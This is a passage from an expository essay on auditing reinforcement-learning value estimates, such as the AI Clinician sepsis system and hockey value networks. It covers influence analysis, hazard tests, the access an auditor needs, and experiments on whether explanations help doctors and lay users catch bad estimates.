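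An outsider can sometimes reject an estimate without any patient records. Gottesman and colleagues show how in a footnote to their 2018 study. If survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, then with mortality m, discount γ and an average of T steps, a policy's value is roughly

γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m)

Their discount was 0.95, the average stay was 13 steps and 21 per cent of patients died. The doctors' policy should therefore have a value of about 0.513 × 58 = 30, which agrees with their weighted estimate. But when they evaluated the new policy with a model of how patients move between states, they got about 70. With stays of 13 steps, even a policy under which nobody died would reach 51. A value of 70 would require everyone to survive and stays to be about half as long.

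### Finding the records an estimate depends on

If an estimate depends heavily on a few records, a doctor can look at them and decide whether they are believable. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to find them. A *transition* is one step in a patient's record, consisting of the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. Its influence is the change in the policy's estimated value from removing that step, divided by the original estimate.

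Suppose an estimate is the average of ten similar records, nine with a value of 40 and one with a value of 90. The average is 45. Removing the 90 lowers it to 40, a change of 11 per cent, while removing one of the 40s changes it by only about 1 per cent. The researchers used a threshold of 5 per cent, so a doctor would have to look at only the record with the 90.

In real treatment data, each value also affects the values of earlier steps, so removing one record can change many others. Recalculating everything for each record would take too long. Gottesman and colleagues instead derived formulas that give the exact influence for several kinds of estimate, including averages over similar patients. Three outcomes are possible:

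- If no record has a large influence, the estimate is at least stable.
- If some do, an expert checks whether they look typical.
- If an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, the data can't support an estimate.

The researchers tried this method on a tumour-growth simulator, where they knew the right answer. With enough data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth. With less data, it found a sequence that led to such a dead end, and the estimate was off by 38 per cent. In another case, the flagged records were extreme outliers and the estimate was off by 23 per cent.

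The researchers then worked with an intensive-care doctor on real records of patients with low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation gave each patient the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions from 346 patient records. In one, which had an influence of 29 per cent, the patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply but nobody had given any treatment. The patient was alert and had normal readings before and after, so the doctor judged that the low reading was a measurement error or a harmless brief episode. In another, a patient suddenly deteriorated but received fluids only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected each record, the method no longer flagged it.

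A doctor found two probable errors by looking at very few records, which is impressive. But the method can miss an error that affects many records a little. If every time stamp were an hour late, removing a single record would hardly change the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues also ran these experiments on estimates that average over similar patients, not on neural networks. In a neural network, removing a record could change values everywhere.

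### Testing for obvious hazards

An outsider can recognise some bad recommendations without estimating what would have happened to the patient. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards for the AI Clinician. Three of these researchers had also worked on the original system. The table gives the number of recorded situations where each hazard could arise and how often doctors made the hazardous choice. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has.

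| Hazard | Situations | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, excess fluid and high central venous pressure, but the maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

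The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors for three of the hazards. For the third row of the table, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. These are the totals across 984,269 recorded decision points:

| Who chose | Hazardous choices | Compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
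| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 7% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

These differences are modest, and the retrained system had an advantage because its training penalized exactly the choices in the test. Some of the doctors' choices may also have been reasonable. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suspect they did so deliberately. Some patients near the end of life may also have remained in the data. Doctors may have had other good reasons that were not in the records, which were the AI Clinician's only source of information.

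With this test, a hospital can see how often the system recommends something that experts consider dangerous, but not whether its other recommendations are good. A system could avoid all four hazards and still recommend the wrong dose for most patients.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy from the records. They report 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the retrained one. On the original scale, 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Komorowski and colleagues reported mortality of 22.5 per cent, which should give the doctors a score of about 55 before discounting. Unless the scale was different, these estimates are much less convincing than the counts of hazardous choices.

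### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor needs different access for each of these checks:

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Calibration of the hockey values | The network's outputs for past events, and the match records |
| Hazards | Recommendations for patients in hazardous situations |
| Calculator check | The reported value, the reward, the discount, the mortality and the length of stay |
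| Importance weighting | Recommendations, and full records of patients' conditions, treatments and outcomes |
| Influential records | The same records, and the program that calculates the estimate |
| Stability after retraining | The training code and data |
| How the network calculates its output | The weights |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least *black-box access*, the ability to give the system inputs and see its outputs. Auditors can then try new cases instead of relying on examples the company picked, and they can use the same tests on a table, a tree or a neural network. The paper adds that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the company uses the same version it gave the auditor and the auditor tries the kinds of cases that come up in use.

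Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a system's outputs. There is good reason to agree in the case of action values, because neither the outputs nor the weights show how the developers defined the reward or how many patients' data a value is based on. To check these, an auditor needs the reward definition and the training data.

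With the code and data, an auditor can also test whether the recommendations depend on chance. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a treatment policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Picking at random from the 25 possible treatments would give about 4 per cent. A doctor who saw only one of these policies would not know that another run could have recommended a different treatment.

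The AI Clinician is unusually open to this kind of audit. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page provides the code, although researchers have to obtain the patient data from the original providers under licence. The first outside attempt was still largely inconclusive. Jeter and colleagues used their own model and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this did not test whether their own results could be reproduced, and that it left out one of the hardest choices in sepsis, whether to start a drug at all. An auditor who ran the released code on the original study's patients would avoid both objections.

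## Do explanations help users catch a bad estimate?

An auditor can spend months on the records behind an estimate, but a doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to judge a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation of it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, describe how people expect the explanation to help her. She sees a bad recommendation, reads the reasons for it, notices that they are faulty or don't fit the patient, and rejects the recommendation. Any of these steps can fail. The explanation may look the same whether or not the estimate is right, she may not read it, or she may read it and follow the recommendation anyway.

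### The leak in the hockey data

The clearest success comes from hockey, where experts doubted an early tree's splits on event duration and so led Sun and colleagues to the leak in their data. As a hypothetical example of how information about goals can leak into duration, suppose a program measures an event's duration as the game-clock time until the next event. The clock stops when a goal is scored and restarts at the face-off, so every shot that scores has a duration of zero. The network can then recognise goals by their duration and give those shots high values, for a reason that no coach could use.

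Sun and colleagues' claim that such a fault is "almost impossible to spot" without a readable model seems too strong. Because duration correlated strongly with the network's values, an analyst could have found the leak in minutes, without a tree, by correlating each input variable with the output. The tree may still have been the better tool, because it showed the variable to people who knew it was odd.

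This is one anecdote, without a comparison group. Sun and colleagues don't report how many experts saw the tree, how many of them noticed the splits, or whether they also objected to splits that turned out to be fine. The leak also happened to be in a variable where frequent splits looked suspicious. People expect the time remaining to matter, so if the error had been in that variable, frequent splits on it would have seemed reasonable.

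### A fault that eight people noticed

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment with a control group. Researchers at Oregon State University recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. The participants watched a trained system play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decisions. They predicted each choice before seeing it. One group also saw reward bars, which split each action value by type of reward. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither.

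At the end, all participants described how the system made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005).

The system's values also contained a fault. Even the values for attacking enemies included large penalties for damaging friendly forts, although the trained system seemed never to attack a friend if it had another choice. The researchers traced this to SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the system follows during training. That policy included random moves, some of which hit friends.

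The effect can be large. Suppose one of the four targets is always a friendly fort, and hitting it loses 100 points. A system that picks a target at random in one decision out of ten hits the fort in one decision out of 40, losing an average of 2.5 points per decision. With the experiment's discount of 0.9, the losses from all later decisions in a long game add up to 2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 22.5 points. Every action value is then 22.5 points too low for the finished system, which no longer makes random moves.

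Eight participants pointed out this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half of the 124 participants had seen them, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would be from that half is about 1 in 256. But the researchers sorted the descriptions by 18 themes, which makes one such pattern less surprising. People without the bars also had little chance of seeing the fault, because it showed in the estimates and hardly at all in the play. The bars made it possible to find the fault. Most of the people who had them still didn't mention it, though nobody had asked them to look for one.

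More explanation sometimes made people worse at predicting the system's move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation predicted it correctly least often, and the control group did so most often. The group with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One participant who had tried to use everything complained that it was "confusing all around".

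### Eighty-six doctors and two drugs

Students watching a game have little at stake and no expertise to draw on. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues tested 86 intensive-care doctors using the AI Clinician's recommendations for sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw the doses that doctors in the records had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation.

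The researchers then compared the doses that doctors chose for the same patient with and without the extra information. The table gives the average size of the change, in either direction:

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both versions of the AI's advice, but not for the other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation made no measurable difference. Doctors also spent no longer on cases with an explanation, taking about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

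The explanation was weak. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average of the group the AI Clinician had assigned them to. If a patient's age matched the group's average exactly, age would head the list, even if it had no bearing on the dose. Several doctors said the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues place this kind of explanation at the lower end of what cognitive science would count as a full explanation.

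Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the experiment could measure how far advice moved doctors but not whether they resisted bad advice. A good explanation could leave the average shift unchanged. Suppose it moves doctors 10 ml per hour further towards good advice and 10 ml per hour less towards bad advice. If half the advice is good, the average shift is the same as if the explanation had no effect.

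### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors reject bad advice. The researchers put 38 doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses for six patients with sepsis, before and after a screen displayed recommendations from a fictitious AI system. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves so that they would know which were bad. Four of the six were safe and two were dangerous. One dangerous recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

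The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out:

| Recommendation | Cases | Doctors would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% |
| Safe | 152 | 29% |

The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92 per cent when it includes the doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The nurse then followed a script to argue for the unsafe dose, and she changed the doctors' minds only 5 per cent of the time.

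These doctors were good at spotting doses that the researchers had deliberately made extreme. Less obvious errors would probably get through more often. The doctors also stopped a lot of safe advice. If a real system gave 10 unsafe recommendations in 1,000 and doctors behaved as they did here, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones.

Whether the explanations contributed is a separate question. The screen showed four of them around the recommendation. One described in words the difference in action value between the recommended dose and the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important readings, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. Nagendran and colleagues successfully tracked the eyes of nineteen of the doctors with special glasses and counted how often their gaze rested on each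 part of the screen.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average explanation | 75 | 94 |

The difference was significant for the whole screen but not for the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the recommendation attracted almost all of the extra attention. However, the average of 19 extra looks at explanations seems to be for each explanation. If so, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra looks, or nearly a third, which fits the conclusion poorly. The researchers acknowledge that their study, with 19 doctors, was too small to settle the matter.

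The main difficulty, which a larger sample wouldn't have removed, is that each patient's four explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous. A doctor who read them carefully could at most notice that they didn't fit the dose. The researchers kept the explanations the same to simplify the experiment, but this meant they carried no information about which advice was bad. Real explanations would often change with the dose. Every doctor also saw all four explanations, so there was no comparison group without them.

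Doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, which they might have done if they were investigating it. They most likely recognised the dose as absurd and needed no further evidence.

Nagendran and colleagues cite two other experiments with deliberately poor advice or explanations. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave clinicians antidepressant recommendations, and explanations didn't stop them from following the poor ones. Shafti and colleagues (2022) studied people who weren't clinicians. Advice influenced them more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. If people trust advice more just because it comes with an explanation, the explanation can make a bad estimate harder to catch.

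### Accepting half a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients from hospital records. The researchers chose patients for whom their rebuilt AI Clinician's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did. Each clinician treated one patient without advice and one with the recommendation alone. For the third, a chart showed how the system had classified the patient. For the last, a chart ranked five possible treatments by action value and used colour to show how often doctors had chosen each.

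On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful with the explanation of the patient's state than with the recommendation alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their confidence in the treatment they chose didn't change significantly, and neither did their decisions. They chose the AI's treatment in about 42 per cent of cases with each version, compared with 33 per cent when they hadn't seen the recommendation. They made 24 decisions with each version, so the gap between 33 and 42 per cent is two decisions.

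The recordings help explain why agreement barely moved. Seven clinicians ignored the system, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of the recommendation. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might start the vasopressor as advised but add fluid, change the amount, or give fluid first and wait an hour or two.

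An action value no longer applies when a doctor negotiates by accepting only part of a recommendation, though negotiating may be sensible. The AI Clinician's value for a treatment covers one combination of fluid and vasopressor, and it assumes that doctors follow the system's policy from then on. A doctor who accepts half of the combination has chosen a different one, which has its own entry in the table of recommended treatments. If she also plans to use her own judgement four hours later, the table has no value for that plan.

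Few clinicians would guess from a bar chart how uncertain an estimate is. One asked whether a higher score meant better outcomes and then said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." The chart led that clinician to follow such an estimate. Another dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that very few doctors had done so in similar cases. That could be a good reason, since the estimated values of rare treatments have the least evidence behind them, but the clinician could also have been deferring to what doctors usually do.

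Clinicians caught one weakness without any explanation. The system's third level of fluid is 75 ml over four hours, and one clinician compared giving so little to "sprinkling water on her". The levels are low because the system bases them on the doses in the records, where many of the four-hour blocks involve little fluid. The clinician could see the problem from the recommended dose alone because she knew what a normal dose is.

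All the clinicians in the experiment saw the versions in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences between versions. They also found the cases harder with the chart of alternatives than without AI, by 1.08 points out of seven. Sivaraman and colleagues think the charts may have led people to consider more factors. Considering more factors might be worth the effort when the advice is bad, but the experiment couldn't test this because the cases had no known right answers.

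### Confident and wrong

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether users can judge which explanations help them. If they can, developers could simply ask them. The study trained four systems to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost points for as long as it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a scene from the game with an explanation and had to say which goal the system was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

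| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar scene from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next move, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next move almost as well as the video, but the answers they gave using it were little better than guesses. They were second most accurate with the forecast of rewards, but rated it lowest. When people were "very confident" about an answer based on the next move, they were right 20.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, though there were only 48 such answers.

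The forecast is the only one of the four that explains the system's estimates of future reward. Most of its success came from the system that tried to die, which people identified 50.5 per cent of the time. Only that system had negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs. They identified the other three goals about 30 per cent of the time on average. The forecast therefore helped people notice a very unusual reward, but hardly helped them tell one ordinary reward from another. A hockey club would need to do the latter to find out whether a network rewards the next goal or the final result.

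A simple explanation for the video's lead is that it lets people watch the system play. Watching would help less with a network like the hockey one, which only rates what others do.

The medical experiments also give little reason to rely on users' ratings. In the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. In the simulated ward, ratings were unrelated to how often doctors looked at each explanation. Doctors there rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked at them more than at any other explanation, relative to their size on the screen. They may have needed longer to read the past cases, which had more text.

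Users' opinions still matter, because a doctor who finds a chart useless will probably stop opening it, even if it could help. But a developer who reports only that clinicians found an explanation helpful has not shown that it helps them reject a bad dose.

### What a test of the hockey tree would need

To show that explanations help people catch bad estimates, an experiment needs estimates that the researchers know to be bad and a group of people who see no explanation. Most of these studies have one or the other:

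| Experiment | Bad estimates or advice known? | Group or condition without explanations? | Surrogate tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey experts | Yes, after the leak came to light | No | Yes |
| Strategy game | Yes | Yes | No |
| 86 doctors at a computer | No | Yes | No |
| Simulated ward | Yes | No | No |
| 24 clinicians thinking aloud | No | Yes | No |

Only the strategy game has both, and there the explanation helped a few people. None of these experiments compared coaches or clinicians who were given a surrogate tree with colleagues who had none. The latest test with doctors appeared in February 2025.

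The medical results are also weak evidence about whether a coach could find a fault in a value network by reading a tree. The AI Clinician keeps its values in a table, and the explanations of patient groups covered only how it sorted patients. The system in the simulated ward didn't exist. Still, the doctors' indifference to these explanations is a reason to doubt that a chart will make advice safer.

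Sun and colleagues could test this directly by training several hockey networks, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as a leak in one variable. Hockey experts would then judge which networks to trust, using the values alone, the values with a ranking of the variables, or the values with a tree. Including sound networks would show whether the tree helps experts spot faults or just makes them distrust every network.

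Two studies of game-playing systems used methods that could be used in part of a test of whether explanations help users catch a bad estimate. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked people which of two systems was malfunctioning, showed them explanations of both, and asked again. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to see explanations and 33 to see none, to test whether explanations help people identify why a system failed.

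Recruiting enough experts would be the hard part. Suppose 10 per cent of them would spot a planted fault from the values alone and 30 per cent would spot it with the tree. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference needs

n = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59

people in each group, where 7.84 reflects that 80 per cent chance and the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Comparing just two groups would therefore take about 118 experts, three times as many as the doctors in the simulated ward. Having each expert judge several networks would reduce the number.

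Spotting a fault also doesn't fix it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) sets a stricter standard in its title. The hockey experts could see that event duration mattered too much, but finding the leak took Sun and colleagues, who had the data and the code.
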